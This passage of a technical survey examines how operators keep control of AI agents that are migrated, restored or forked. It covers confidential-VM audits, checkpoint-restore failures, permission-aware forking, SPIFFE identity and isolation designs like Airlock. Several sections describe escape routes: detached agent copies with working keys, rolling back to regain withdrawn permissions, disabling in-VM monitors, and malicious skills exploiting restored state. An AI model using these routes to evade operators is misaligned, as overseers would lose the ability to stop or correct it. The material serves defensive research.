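TDX requires that only one instance of a migrating machine run at any time, and the start token enforces this. An ordinary hypervisor could resume the source copy by mistake and create a fork. With TDX, the protected software on the two hosts prevents that even if both hypervisors are hostile. The rule covers only a single machine during a migration, so it doesn't prevent an operator from starting a second machine from the same disk image, with the same saved instructions and credentials.

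The migration policy is more explicit than in AMD's specification, but somebody still has to write it, and if it accepts an old security version, the service VMs will approve a move to a vulnerable host. The customer also has to make sure the service VM bound to the machine is trustworthy, because it handles the session keys that protect the machine's memory.

### What the audit found

Google and Intel carried out the audit in the second and third quarters of 2025 and published it in February 2026. Swidowski and colleagues concentrated on the two main additions to the TDX module since version 1.0, live migration and the ability to run nested virtual machines inside a protected one. These added 34,862 lines of code, about 8,000 of which contain definitions and tables for the machine's settings, including the tables that migration uses.

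The researchers read the code and built tools to test it on a real processor. They also used Google's Gemini models to search 97 functions for a type of flaw in which the processor briefly reads forbidden data while guessing what a program will do next. Gemini produced about 200 reports, which the researchers spent three days narrowing to 16 plausible cases. Nine of these already had fixes and five were new.

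The audit identified five vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Severity (out of 10) | Where it was | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Import of a migrating machine | Full access to the machine |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Reading of migration data | Some of the TDX module's own memory |
| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Binding of a service VM | Some of the TDX module's own memory |
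| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | Handling of processor registers | Some of the TDX module's own memory |
| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | Release of encryption keys and processor state | Some of the TDX module's own memory |

Three of the five flaws were in code that a migration uses. The most serious involved a setting that makes a protected machine debuggable, which gives the hypervisor complete access to its memory and state. Developers need this setting for testing, and attestation reports show it so that customers can refuse to trust a debuggable machine. A machine that can migrate is not supposed to be debuggable.

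The module checked this setting when it read it from the incoming data, but not again when the import was complete. An attacker who controlled the destination's hypervisor could change the setting between those two points, then read the agent's credentials or alter its state, which could include the approval rules in its harness. This was possible even if the customer had a correct configuration, a verified report, an honest source host and a trusted migration service VM. The researchers demonstrated the flaw with a working test, which is much stronger evidence than a suspicious line of code.

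Intel fixed the flaw by adding a new state to the import process, so that the ordinary setup function can no longer run once an import has begun. Intel says that module version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor, fixes all five vulnerabilities, as do later versions. Customers received the updates between September and December 2025. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against users of its confidential VMs.

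Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check their attestation reports and make sure migration is disabled until the fix is fully deployed. After that, customers should still review the migration policy and the minimum security version it accepts. Intel planned to update its attestation process after the disclosure so that customers could tell whether a host had the fix.

Some attacks failed. A host might export the same memory page repeatedly and compare the encrypted copies to learn whether the contents had changed. The module prevents this with a counter that makes each encrypted copy different, even if the contents are the same. The counter would eventually return to an earlier value, but only after $2^{64}$ steps. The researchers assumed that a processor running at 5 billion cycles per second could advance the counter by 512 every 10,000 cycles. The wait would then be

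$$\frac{2^{64}}{512} \times \frac{10{,}000}{5 \times 10^{9}} \text{ seconds} \approx 2{,}285 \text{ years}$$

They also looked at what information a machine can get about its processor after a move. The module keeps the configured values the same, and they found no case in which a difference between hosts weakened a machine's security.

The researchers did not review the migration service VM because they did not consider it ready. This VM checks the other host's evidence, so a mistake in it could allow a move to a destination that the policy forbids. They also had no source code for MCHECK, which verifies the platform's configuration. The audit excluded the Intel software that signs attestation reports, the hypervisor, device drivers, and attacks that reveal patterns of memory access.

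Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module with live migration, and Swidowski and colleagues report that this review found several vulnerabilities. Google's audit then found more in the production version, which suggests that a single review is not enough for code this complicated.

### How far a proof and an audit can go

A proof covers every sequence of steps the model allows, including those nobody would think to test. That is how Paradžik and colleagues found an unexpected weakness in AMD's design. A code audit could easily miss it because each piece of firmware might work exactly as specified. When a machine that has just arrived on host B sends a properly encrypted request, there is no obvious reason for the firmware there to reject it.

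But a proof about a model can't rule out mistakes in the code. A model with the same level of detail would probably treat the import of a machine's settings as one step. The TDX flaw depended on something happening halfway through that step, so a proof could show that the import was safe in the model while the real module was vulnerable. Verifying the firmware itself can narrow this gap. According to Paradžik and colleagues, researchers have done this for Arm's confidential VMs.

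The audit examined the real module on real hardware, so there is little doubt that the flaws it found exist, but it may have missed others. The researchers also ran an automatic code checker, and all of its warnings about memory safety were false alarms.

The two studies looked at different products, so neither confirms the other's findings, but they agree about migration. With migration disabled, the AMD model has none of the five failures, and the worst TDX flaw cannot be exploited. Both studies conclude that, with migration enabled, security depends on a policy about which firmware the destination may run. Neither examined the program that enforces this policy. Paradžik and colleagues had to assume that migration agents could communicate securely, because AMD's specification doesn't describe how, and Google's team left the migration service VM out of its audit.

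For an agent with valuable credentials, disabling migration is safer for now. Every move then requires a shutdown and restart, as it does on many machines with an accelerator. An operator who needs live migration should at least set a minimum firmware version and request a new report before sending the agent any secrets.

### Stopping and inspecting a confidential VM

Confidential VMs protect a customer from the host. This also affects an operator who wants to use the host to control an agent:

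| Action by the host | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Stop running the machine or destroy it | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off its network | Yes | Yes |
| Read its memory while it runs | Yes | No, unless the machine is debuggable |
| Keep a readable copy of its memory as evidence | Yes | No, only an encrypted copy |
| Return it to an earlier state | Yes | Not if the protections work as designed |
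| Move it to an isolated host | Yes | Only if its migration policy allows this |

The host can stop a virtual machine because TDX protects the secrecy and integrity of the machine's contents but doesn't guarantee that it will run. The hypervisor controls the processor time and memory that the machine needs, and can withhold them. Google's researchers found that a hypervisor could also shut down the whole TDX module by giving it an invalid value. Intel decided not to change this because a hostile host could just as easily switch off the computer. A host-side kill switch therefore needs no cooperation from the agent, and an agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can't use the encryption to keep itself running.

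The operator still has to find the right host. An attestation report can help, but with SEV-SNP the chip identifier may be misleading if migration is allowed. An honest provider's records are probably a better guide, and the operator can't rely on a dishonest provider to stop the agent anyway. Revoking the agent's credentials works as it did before the move.

Losing the ability to inspect memory is a bigger loss. If an operator suspects that an agent has left a hidden program running on an ordinary virtual machine, the host can copy the memory and search it without alerting the agent. On a confidential VM, the host gets only encrypted data. The detectors that Kourai and Utsunomiya wanted to move along with a virtual machine would have the same problem if they inspected its memory, even if they arrived on time. A detector that watches network traffic would still work, although it can't read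 messages that the agent has encrypted.

The host can still observe some of what happens inside the machine. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses research in which a host traced the memory-access patterns of TDX machines, a kind of leak that AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP also excludes. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a more serious flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious host read SEV-SNP memory and forge attestation reports. An operator shouldn't rely on such leaks for oversight, because attackers can use them too and manufacturers try to close the serious ones.

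A monitor inside the machine can observe the agent, and the launch measurement can show that the monitor was present at launch. But if the agent has administrator rights, it may be able to switch the monitor off. Nested virtual machines might solve this. The operator could run the agent in an inner machine and the monitor in the outer one, so that the agent could not reach the monitor and the host could not read either. When the provider migrated the outer machine, the monitor would move with the agent. The Google audit covered this nesting feature, but not this use of it.

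Operators have to make these choices before the agent starts. The host can inspect a machine that starts as debuggable, but the operator should not give that machine any secrets. With TDX, the host also has to bind the migration service VM before the machine's measurement is complete. An operator who discovers a problem later cannot turn on inspection for the running agent. They can query a monitor that is already inside the machine, or stop the machine and lose whatever was only in its memory.

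## Experiments on agents that were restored, copied or moved

When live migration is disabled, an operator moves an agent by shutting it down and rebuilding it elsewhere from saved files. In 2026, several research groups tested AI agents by moving them this way or by returning them to an earlier state. The moves went well as long as the agent, the operator and the software all followed the protocol. Returning an agent to an earlier state often caused errors, even when the software restored exactly what it had saved.

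### Moving an agent in six phases

The moves in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* use Enoch, open-source software for long-running personal agents. Enoch treats an agent as an identity record, a private memory that includes unfinished work, and a particular version of its program code. Everything else can change in a move, which has six phases:

1. Quiesce and fence: the source stops accepting work, finishes or cancels what is in progress, and raises its authority epoch, a number that shows which copy may act for the agent.
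2. Checkpoint: Enoch records the identity, code version, memory, pending tasks and its place in each stream of messages.
3. Validate: the software checks the files' hashes, the agent's recorded history and whether the destination can do what the tasks require.
4. Bind: the destination connects the agent to its own model, chat service and credentials.
5. Rehydrate: the destination installs the memory and opens new sessions, but accepts no work yet.
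6. Verify and resume: after some health checks, the destination takes a new epoch, sorts out any actions whose outcome is unclear, and continues the same tasks.

Enoch's authority rule allows at most one cooperating copy to act for the agent, and the epoch works much like a fencing token. The saved agent carries the source's epoch, $g_s$. If the destination's own last epoch was $g_d$, it has to start with a number $g$ such that

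$$g > \max(g_s, g_d)$$

Within one installation, Enoch checks the epoch before each guarded action, so it rejects an old process that resumes late. Between hosts, which share no lock, preventing two active copies depends on the operator. After a failed move, Enoch lets the source restart if the operator confirms that the destination is inactive, but it does not contact the destination to check. If the operator is wrong, both copies would be active.

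A new host may also give the agent different abilities. Under the protocol, Enoch should stop the task if an ability is missing, rather than pick another provider, and any extra ability needs new authorization. The researchers checked the first rule with a scripted task that required an isolated workspace, and Enoch refused the task before taking any outside action. They report no live move that tested either rule, although both are important to an agent's controls.

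### Results of the moves

In the most realistic test, the researchers moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back. They then switched its harness and model from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally its chat service from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity, memory, code version and 22 old task numbers throughout. However, it had no unfinished work, and the researchers did not test whether it could answer a message on Telegram. They published only a redacted summary because the agent's memory is private.

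Another test moved an unfinished task from a laptop to a desktop. The agent tidied four records on the laptop and saved the result. The desktop verified the saved file, continued the task and produced the correct totals. Enoch blocked the copy on the laptop from restarting.

In the main study, agents moved from Codex to Muse, a chat assistant, and back. Each agent had a new identity, three numbers to add and a multiplier. Codex added the numbers and saved the subtotal, Muse multiplied it, and Codex then recalled the result along with a memory marker from each host. All five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five matched controls in which agents did the same arithmetic but stayed on one host.

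Five successes are weak evidence of reliability. If each trip failed independently with probability $p$, all five would succeed with probability $(1-p)^5$, which is above 5 percent for any $p$ up to about 0.45. An operator supervised every trip and relayed the exchange with Muse. An operator also had to recover an earlier pilot, which the researchers leave out of the results. The trips shared one Muse conversation, so Muse's answers are poor evidence that it was using the memory that had moved. The researchers' direct comparison of the saved files is better evidence.

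The study included 14 agent exports, counting a qualification run and a planned fault, and each time the copy left behind would not run.

In the planned fault, the researchers killed the Muse process after Enoch had published a request and before any reply. Enoch paused the task with the subtotal intact, and a new process completed it once. The researchers also submitted a reply labelled with the dead process's request number, and the software rejected it. That number identifies one attempt at one request and is separate from the epoch, so the test doesn't show that Enoch would reject a whole agent that reappeared on another host. The researchers also didn't test a crash partway through an outside action such as a payment, which is the hardest moment for a crash.

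The protocol explicitly does not cover a detached copy with credentials it can use independently. If someone copies an agent's files and keys before a move and runs them with different software, Enoch's fence has no effect on that copy. Slack or Telegram would accept the copy's messages because they do not check Enoch's epochs. The researchers did not test such a copy, but they note that stopping one would require revoked credentials, fencing by the service provider or an outside authority service.

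### Returning an agent to an earlier state

Moving an agent to a new host from an old checkpoint has the same effect as rolling it back on its current host. The agent resumes with old memories, although the world has changed since the checkpoint was saved.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five products that save and restore agents. LangGraph and CrewAI save the harness's records, such as the conversation and the list of finished steps. Hermes and Cline mainly save project files. E2B saves a whole sandbox, including its running processes.

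The researchers ran 347 tasks on each product, or 1,735 runs in all. The tasks came from two standard collections and included command-line work, database queries and chores in a simulated household. For each run, the researchers picked a random checkpoint, restored it with the product's own command and repeated the later steps where necessary. They looked for five kinds of failure:

- Missing state: the checkpoint omits something the agent relies on. The agent's records might show that a file passed a security check when the file itself has gone back to an unchecked version.
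- Mismatched state: the product saves all the parts but restores them from different moments, such as recent conversation history with old files.
- Changed surroundings: the saved state was correct at the time, but something outside the agent has changed since.
- Different repeats: the agent repeats a step and gets a different result, because models and outside services vary.
- Forgotten actions: the agent did something outside the sandbox, such as making a payment, and the restored state has no record of it.

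| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Mismatched state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
| Changed surroundings | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
| Different repeats | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
| Forgotten actions | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

E2B had no missing or mismatched state because it saves a sandbox's files and memory together, but this advantage does not extend to anything outside the sandbox. CrewAI's zero for changed surroundings is less encouraging because, according to Wu and colleagues, CrewAI made its checkpoints before the agent had come to depend on anything outside. Forgotten actions were rare mainly because few tasks did anything lasting through an outside service. They would probably be more common for an agent that sends emails and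 pays invoices.

The researchers counted state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. This definition covers many ordinary errors, so the figures do not mean that two-thirds of restored agents did something dangerous. A group of AI agents identified the failures, and the researchers then labelled every run by hand and found that 98.7 percent of the reported failures were genuine.

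To find out whether attackers could exploit the failures, the researchers sampled 30 and built an attack for each using a malicious skill, an add-on file that tells an agent how to do a job. All 30 attacks worked. In three fuller demonstrations, a Hermes agent released code that still contained malware, a Cline agent set up forwarding on the wrong mailbox, and a LangGraph agent paid twice on one approval. None of these required anyone to tamper with a checkpoint.

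The researchers measured few defences. One experiment, using 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, tested whether an agent should take an outside action before or after saving the checkpoint that records it. If a failure occurred between the two steps, the agent could repeat the action if it had acted first, or skip it if it had saved first. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first and 93 when it saved first. The researchers forced a failure between the steps every time, so these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, but they do show that reordering the steps won't solve it.

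The researchers recommend transactions, lasting records of outside actions, and idempotency guarantees, which let a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. They did not test how well these work with agents. They ran a recent detector for malicious skills on the skill from the Hermes attack, and the detector failed to flag it.

### A withdrawn permission that comes back

Changed surroundings are especially awkward when the thing that has changed is the agent's own permission. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and its harness keeps the list of what it may do in memory:

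| Time | Event | Does the harness allow refunds? | Does the operator allow refunds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The operator permits refunds | Yes | Yes |
| 09:10 | The software saves the agent | Yes | Yes |
| 09:30 | The operator withdraws the permission | No | No |
| 10:00 | The host fails, and another host restores the 09:10 checkpoint | Yes | No |

At 10:01 a customer asks for a refund. The harness approves it, and if the payment service checks only the shop's key, it pays the refund. The agent's own records show no violation. The checkpoint looks normal too, because the permission in it was valid at 09:10.

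Wu and colleagues describe this kind of failure with a function $\Gamma(s, W)$, which equals 1 if the judgments in a saved state $s$ are valid in an outside world $W$, and 0 if they are not. The failure occurs when

$$\Gamma(s, W_{\text{save}}) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad \Gamma(s, W_{\text{restore}}) = 0$$

The obvious remedy is to recheck everything a saved state depends on when restoring it, but the researchers found no general mechanism for this in the products they reviewed.

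Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents software that does it for permissions. Agent libOS sits between an agent and the files, programs and services it uses. Each permission names a resource and what the agent may do with it, and some also have an expiry time or a limited number of uses. When somebody forks an agent from a checkpoint, the software compares the saved permissions with the source agent's current ones and with any limits on the task. The permissions that carry over to the fork satisfy

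$$P_{\text{fork}} \subseteq P_{\text{saved}} \cap P_{\text{now}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

In the refund example, $P_{\text{now}}$ no longer includes refunds, so the fork cannot make them. Agent libOS also drops expired permissions and those with a limited number of uses, since two copies might otherwise each use the same one-time approval. It also discards actions the model had requested that were still pending at the checkpoint.

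Zhang tested the software on 33 tasks, each with a list of allowed and forbidden effects. The actions were scripted, not chosen by a model. With all protections on, the software allowed all 119 permitted attempts, and no unauthorized action took effect. When Zhang switched off the restrictions on forks, one of 120 actions was unauthorized, so the direct evidence for this protection is a single scripted action.

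Zhang also ran 42 trials with a real model. Twelve of them were longer jobs in which the software closed and reopened partway through. All 12 met their safety and task requirements, but none, as Zhang describes them, involved withdrawing a permission before a restore.

Agent libOS also deals with forgotten actions. It records each outside action before sending it. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, it marks the action's outcome as unknown and doesn't automatically repeat it. It passed tests at all six crash points Zhang tried. This should prevent a second payment, for example, but somebody may have to find out whether the first one went through.

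The software has two weaknesses that matter when an agent moves between hosts. It runs as an ordinary Python program, so if an operator lets the agent run shell commands, those commands can act on the host and bypass the software's checks. The comparison also depends on an up-to-date list of permissions. If someone copies the checkpoint and the permission database to another host, and the operator then withdraws a permission on the original host, the copied database will still list that permission.

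### Saving an agent after every action

Old permissions are a bigger problem if there are many old checkpoints, and creating checkpoints now takes very few computing resources. *DeltaBox* describes a sandbox that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the code-repair tasks its developers studied, one step changed on average 12.2 percent of the process's memory and about 0.005 percent of the files.

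DeltaBox saves the files by freezing the layer the agent has been writing to and putting an empty one on top. It saves the process by making a frozen copy that shares most of its memory with the original. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the agent is waiting for the model, so the agent loses no time. Restoring a saved state takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, over 200 times as fast as E2B and over 300 times as fast as another product, CubeSandbox. If DeltaBox has removed the frozen copy to free memory, it restores the process with CRIU in 9.29 milliseconds.

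The developers measured these times on their own system, and the fastest restores work only if the agent has a single thread when DeltaBox saves it. Even so, the speeds make it practical to save an agent after nearly every action. If an agent takes 100 actions and its operator withdraws a permission after the 60th, 60 saved states may still contain it. DeltaBox deletes states that the agent's search can no longer return to, but it does this to free memory and storage, so a state with a withdrawn permission can remain.

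DeltaBox does not save the virtual machine's kernel, the proxy that connects the agent to its model, or files outside the task's folder, so a rule kept in any of those places stays current when the agent returns to an earlier saved state. DeltaBox can also run dozens of forks inside one virtual machine, so an operator can stop them all by destroying that machine.

*Planarian* takes a snapshot ten times faster than a baseline that copies all the files and processes. In tests on system and database administration, it added 1 to 3 percent to task time. It also reverses some changes outside the sandbox. Before an agent edits a database, a proxy saves the original values, and a rollback restores them. The prototype does this only for database commands and rejects any it cannot reverse.

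This method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If an operator corrects a row after the agent edits it, a rollback could overwrite the correction. Undoing one fork's changes could also interfere with another's. If a service cannot give each fork a separate branch of its data, Planarian blocks the fork from reaching that service through the proxy. This block is a useful control, although the developers added it to keep the data consistent.

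Planarian lets an agent request its own rollback or fork, which helps it recover from mistakes. In one test, an agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as much when it could return to earlier states. But if the operator's rules are stored in the sandbox, an agent could also return to a state from before a rule was tightened.

### An agent that tries to keep its access

None of these experiments tested an agent that was trying to avoid its controls. Enoch's agents did simple sums without tools. In *Safe to Resume?*, the attacker controlled a skill or an outside service, and the agents carried on with their tasks in good faith. Zhang's scripts did include forbidden actions, but a script can't look for another route after a refusal. The DeltaBox and Planarian experiments mainly measured speed and success at tasks.

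More runs with cooperative agents would give a better estimate of how often a move fails by accident. They would be little help in assessing an agent that looks for the failing case and then uses it repeatedly. An accidental failure in one in a thousand moves might be acceptable for maintenance, but a hostile agent that could trigger the failure on purpose would need to do so only once.

Researchers could test the detached copy without a hostile model. They could copy an agent and its working keys, move the original according to the protocol, and have a script operate the copy on a third host with Enoch's checks removed. They could then record which services accept the copy's requests, and for how long after the operator revokes each key.

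Testing whether an agent would exploit a rollback requires a real model. Researchers could give the model Planarian's rollback tool and a task that depends on a permission, then withdraw the permission halfway through and keep an older checkpoint that still contains it. The agent could report that it is stuck, look for a permitted alternative, or restore the checkpoint and use the old permission.

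## Prototypes that keep policy attached to the agent's workload

Enoch's fence has no effect on a copied agent that runs without Enoch's software. Three other designs put the rules where the agent's files alone are not enough to escape them. In one, the orchestrator reapplies the agent's declared policy on every host. In another, the destination has to prove its configuration before it receives the agent's keys or saved state. The remaining design sends all the agent's traffic through a separate machine or gateway that enforces the rules. They differ mainly in what the operator has to trust:

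| Design | What the operator has to trust | What happens on a host without the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator reapplies the policy | The orchestrator, its records about each host, and the software on every host that turns policy into rules | The agent may start with some rules missing |
| The destination proves its configuration | The processor's maker, the program that checks the proof, and the list of acceptable configurations | The agent's state stays encrypted, so the agent cannot start |
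| Traffic passes through a separate machine or gateway | That machine, and whatever blocks every other route | The agent is cut off, unless the host gives it another route |

An operator can combine these designs, and the existing prototypes often do.

### Naming a workload with SPIFFE and SPIRE

When Kubernetes starts a pod on a new host, it reapplies most of the declared settings, although a restored pod can lose the label that its network policy depends on. The services that an agent uses also have to recognise it after the move, and its IP address may have changed. SPIFFE is a standard for giving workloads names that do not depend on the host. SPIRE is software that issues certificates for those names. It consists of a central server and a helper program on each node. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)

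SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a workload gets its certificate:

1. The operator registers a name for the workload and the conditions it has to meet, such as running under a particular Kubernetes service account.
2. When a node's helper first connects to the server, it proves which node it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it sends an identity document that the server checks with Amazon.
3. The server sends the helper only the registrations that apply to that node, and signs the certificates for them.
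4. The workload requests a certificate through a local socket. The helper gets the caller's process ID from the kernel, looks up the process's properties and returns the certificate whose conditions match.

*AI Identity* (2026) points out that the conditions can include the user ID and a hash of the container image, so a rogue process on the same host cannot simply request another workload's certificate. The local socket requires no password, and *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains that each helper therefore serves only workloads on its own host.

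Suppose a refund agent moves from node A to node B by checkpoint and restore. When its harness requests a new certificate, B's helper inspects the restored process and issues one under the same name. A database that already accepts that name needs no new rule. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for a certificate and five minutes for a JWT, a signed token that some services accept instead.

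The old certificate and its private key may still be in A's memory or in the checkpoint files, and they work until the certificate expires, so the agent may be able to log in to services for up to an hour after an operator deletes its registration to stop it. A registration can have an expiry date, but SPIFFE warns that this is for managing data and is not a security feature. If the agent is forked, two copies on suitable nodes can both get certificates with the same name, and a service that checks only the name cannot block one without blocking the other.

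### What the node check leaves out

SPIFFE covers only authentication. It gives a service a reliable name for the agent, and other software has to decide what the agent may do. By default, SPIRE also does not check that a node has the agent's firewall or proxy.

An operator can partly make up for this by tagging the cloud machines that run the sandbox and registering the agent only for machines with that tag. The server would then not send the registration to untagged machines, so the agent couldn't get a certificate there. But an administrator sets the tag by hand, so if somebody removes the sandbox and leaves the tag, SPIRE will still issue the certificate.

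Live migration creates another gap, because in a cloud the node is usually the virtual machine. Amazon's document identifies the customer's virtual machine, not the physical host underneath. If the provider migrates the virtual machine that the helper runs in, the hypervisor copies the helper too, and nothing in the steps above would make it prove its location again. SPIRL's *agent configuration*, which documents another product built on SPIFFE, states that its helper collects host information once, at startup, and workload information at each certificate request. After a live migration, the host information might be out of date even though the workload information would be current.

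Moves between companies are harder still. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that SPIRE relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure, which an agent's operator may not have on somebody else's hosts. Two companies can configure their SPIRE servers to accept each other's certificates so that each recognises the other's agents, but the first company still depends on the second to check its own nodes honestly. The approach is practical within one company. According to *AI Identity*, the payments company Block uses it in production alongside related standards.

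### Moving a virtual TPM

A TPM is a security chip that holds keys and records hashes of the software a machine loads at startup. It gives better evidence than a tag, and SPIRE can use a TPM to identify a node. A virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM, and what the machine can prove after a move depends partly on whether the TPM's state moved with it.

A physical TPM stores the seeds of its main keys inside the chip, but a virtual one has to keep them in software, as *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) explains. If the operator moves the virtual TPM's state to the new host, the virtual machine keeps its identity as a node and can still open disks and secrets locked with the old keys. Any copy of the state left on the source host keeps the same identity. If the operator does not move the state, the machine gets new keys, and somebody has to register them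 and supply the locked secrets again.

For a confidential VM, the host must not be able to read the virtual TPM's state. The customer therefore has to check the VM's launch measurement before delivering the encrypted state and its decryption key. The 2023 design creates a fresh virtual TPM at every start, so there is no saved state to protect. This suits an agent that the operator rebuilds from files, because the new VM must pass attestation again. It does not help after a live migration, because the VM has not restarted. In either case, the virtual TPM's startup record covers only the software inside the VM, so it does not show whether the new host runs the right proxy.

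Researchers met the same difficulty with Intel's SGX, which protects a single program in a region of memory called an enclave. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes two things an enclave loses when it moves to another machine. It loses access to data it sealed on the old machine, because the new machine has a different sealing key. It also loses its monotonic counters, which only go up. A program can use such a counter to recognise an outdated save file, so losing it makes a rollback easier.

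### Releasing the key only after a check

The sealing problem can serve as a safeguard, because a destination that cannot open the agent's state has to get the key from another party. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), the source sends the key only after the destination passes remote attestation. The source then stops handling requests and hands over its current state. Intel's TDX applies the same principle to whole virtual machines.

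Suppose an operator wants to move the refund agent from host A to host B. The agent runs in a confidential VM whose standard image includes a firewall and a supervisor, and the operator's key service has a list of acceptable images.

1. The operator requests the move. Software in the VM on A pauses the agent and encrypts its saved state, and the orchestrator copies the result to B.
2. B starts a new confidential VM, which creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private.
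3. The key service sends the new VM a random number. The VM requests an attestation report that contains this number and a hash of its public key.
4. The key service checks the report's signature, the firmware version and the launch measurement. If B has started an image without the sandbox, the measurement does not match and the key service refuses. B has only an encrypted file, and the operator can resume the agent on A.
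5. If the report is acceptable, the key service encrypts the state key with the VM's public key, so that only this VM can open it.
6. The VM on B restores the agent but keeps it paused while the operator destroys the copy on A.
7. The agent resumes under the current rules and requests a new SPIFFE certificate.

The refusal in the fourth step works only if the hardware measures the sandbox. Docker's proxy, for instance, runs on the host, so the measurement of a virtual machine (VM) would be the same with or without it. The key service would need separate evidence about the host, perhaps from the host's own TPM. The launch measurement also doesn't cover rules that the VM loads after it starts. The key service could send the current rules with the key, which would also replace any old rules in the agent's saved state.

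*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that deterministic software outside the language model should decide what counts as acceptable evidence, because an agent might otherwise approve its own destination.

### TALOS: checking that the program has resumed correctly

In the example, the key service checks the destination but not whether the agent resumes properly. Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management*, present TALOS, a system for moving one protected program between machines that adds this check. It has five security goals:

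- only approved machines can take part;
- nobody can change the program's state in transit without detection;
- the source confirms that the program is running correctly at the destination before it ends the original;
- nobody can reuse messages from an earlier move;
- nobody can use a move to create clones or exhaust the destination's resources.

Each machine runs a migration service inside an enclave. When a machine joins, a trusted server verifies this service, signs a certificate for its key and supplies a reference pattern of the system calls each program should make while reloading its state. The server is not involved in later moves, which have three phases.

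In the first, the destination requests the program and presents its certificate. The source checks the certificate and refuses if it is invalid, so a machine the server never approved cannot get the program. If it is valid, the two services agree on a shared key $K$. The source then suspends the program, encrypts its state and sends it with a random nonce.

The destination then decrypts the state, launches the program and watches it reload. It records where the program's code and data sit in memory and which system calls the program makes, and returns a proof:

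$$\text{proof} = \mathrm{HMAC}_K\big(H(\text{symbols} \,\|\, \text{segments} \,\|\, \text{system calls}) \,\|\, \text{nonce}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash and $\|$ joins the items. The symbols and segments describe how the program is laid out in memory. In the last phase, the source recomputes the value from its own reference and ends the original program if the two values match.

Keeping the original until the proof arrives protects against losing the program in a failed move. However, the proof can be lost on its way back after the destination has started the program, which leaves the source waiting. The TALOS algorithms set no time limit on this wait. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a similar protocol with timers, in which the machines treat a move as failed if it does not finish in time. The source still cannot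 determine from a timeout whether the other copy is running. In TDX, by contrast, the source gives up the right to run the virtual machine before the destination starts it.

The researchers built TALOS for SGX by changing 30 lines of Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run in SGX enclaves. They also adapted the checking part to Keystone, an open-source enclave system for RISC-V processors. On SGX, they ran each test 1,000 times per type of program. They report that a move takes about 550 milliseconds, but their times for its three phases (259, 462 and 86 milliseconds) add up to about 807. One step's average is also higher than its listed maximum, so at least one of the figures is wrong. A move probably takes between half a second and a second, plus the time to send the data, since a comparison with the copying tool rsync left out network delays. In that comparison, TALOS took about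 twice as long as rsync, which does none of TALOS's checks.

Vasileaidis and colleagues tested migration with ordinary programs, not AI agents. In their security analysis, they describe what an attacker would have to achieve to defeat each protection and briefly explain why this should be infeasible. Their analysis is much less thorough than the machine-checked analysis of AMD's design.

TALOS would need some additions to preserve an agent's controls. The program's code and state move together, so approval rules inside the harness would move too, but a firewall on the host would not. The enrolment server could refuse to certify machines without the right firewall, but somebody could remove the firewall after the certificate is issued. The trace of system calls ends once the program has reloaded its state, so it does not record what the agent does afterwards.

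### Airlock: a separate machine for the rules

When a supervisor runs inside the agent's own virtual machine, the agent can disable it by taking over the machine's kernel. No check at launch can remove this weakness. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the agent and its supervisor in two confidential VMs on the same host. The design uses Arm's confidential VM technology and protects the two VMs from each other and from the host.

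The agent's VM has no network card or disk that it can use by itself. To open a web page, the agent makes an ordinary connection request. A small program in its VM passes the request to the Airlock VM through memory that only the two VMs share. The supervisor there checks the destination and request type against the user's policy, makes the connection through its own network card and relays the data. Like Docker's proxy, it also replaces the agent's dummy credentials with real ones.

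File access works much the same way. The agent's whole file system is in the Airlock VM, which checks each request that reaches it against a list of permitted paths. An agent that takes over its own kernel can make any request, but it still has to send it to the Airlock VM.

The processor's firmware makes sure the right two VMs are connected. Each VM gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by its launch measurement. The firmware checks that the policies agree and that the measurements match. It then connects the shared memory and removes any memory that the agent's VM shared with the host. After that, neither VM can change its policy. The agent's VM receives its policy at startup and the Airlock VM receives its own later, probably because two measurements cannot each include the other.

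No commercial processor with the Arm technology was available, so the researchers tested the functions in an emulator and measured speed on a small development board that imitated the missing hardware in software. They gave the agent program OpenClaw 12 tasks and ran each six times with Airlock and six times with the same supervisor and agent in one VM:

| Main demand of the task | One VM | Airlock | Change |
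|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 66.7 s | 64.3 s | −4% |
| Memory and computing | 86.0 s | 95.8 s | +11% |
| Network | 104.3 s | 114.1 s | +9% |
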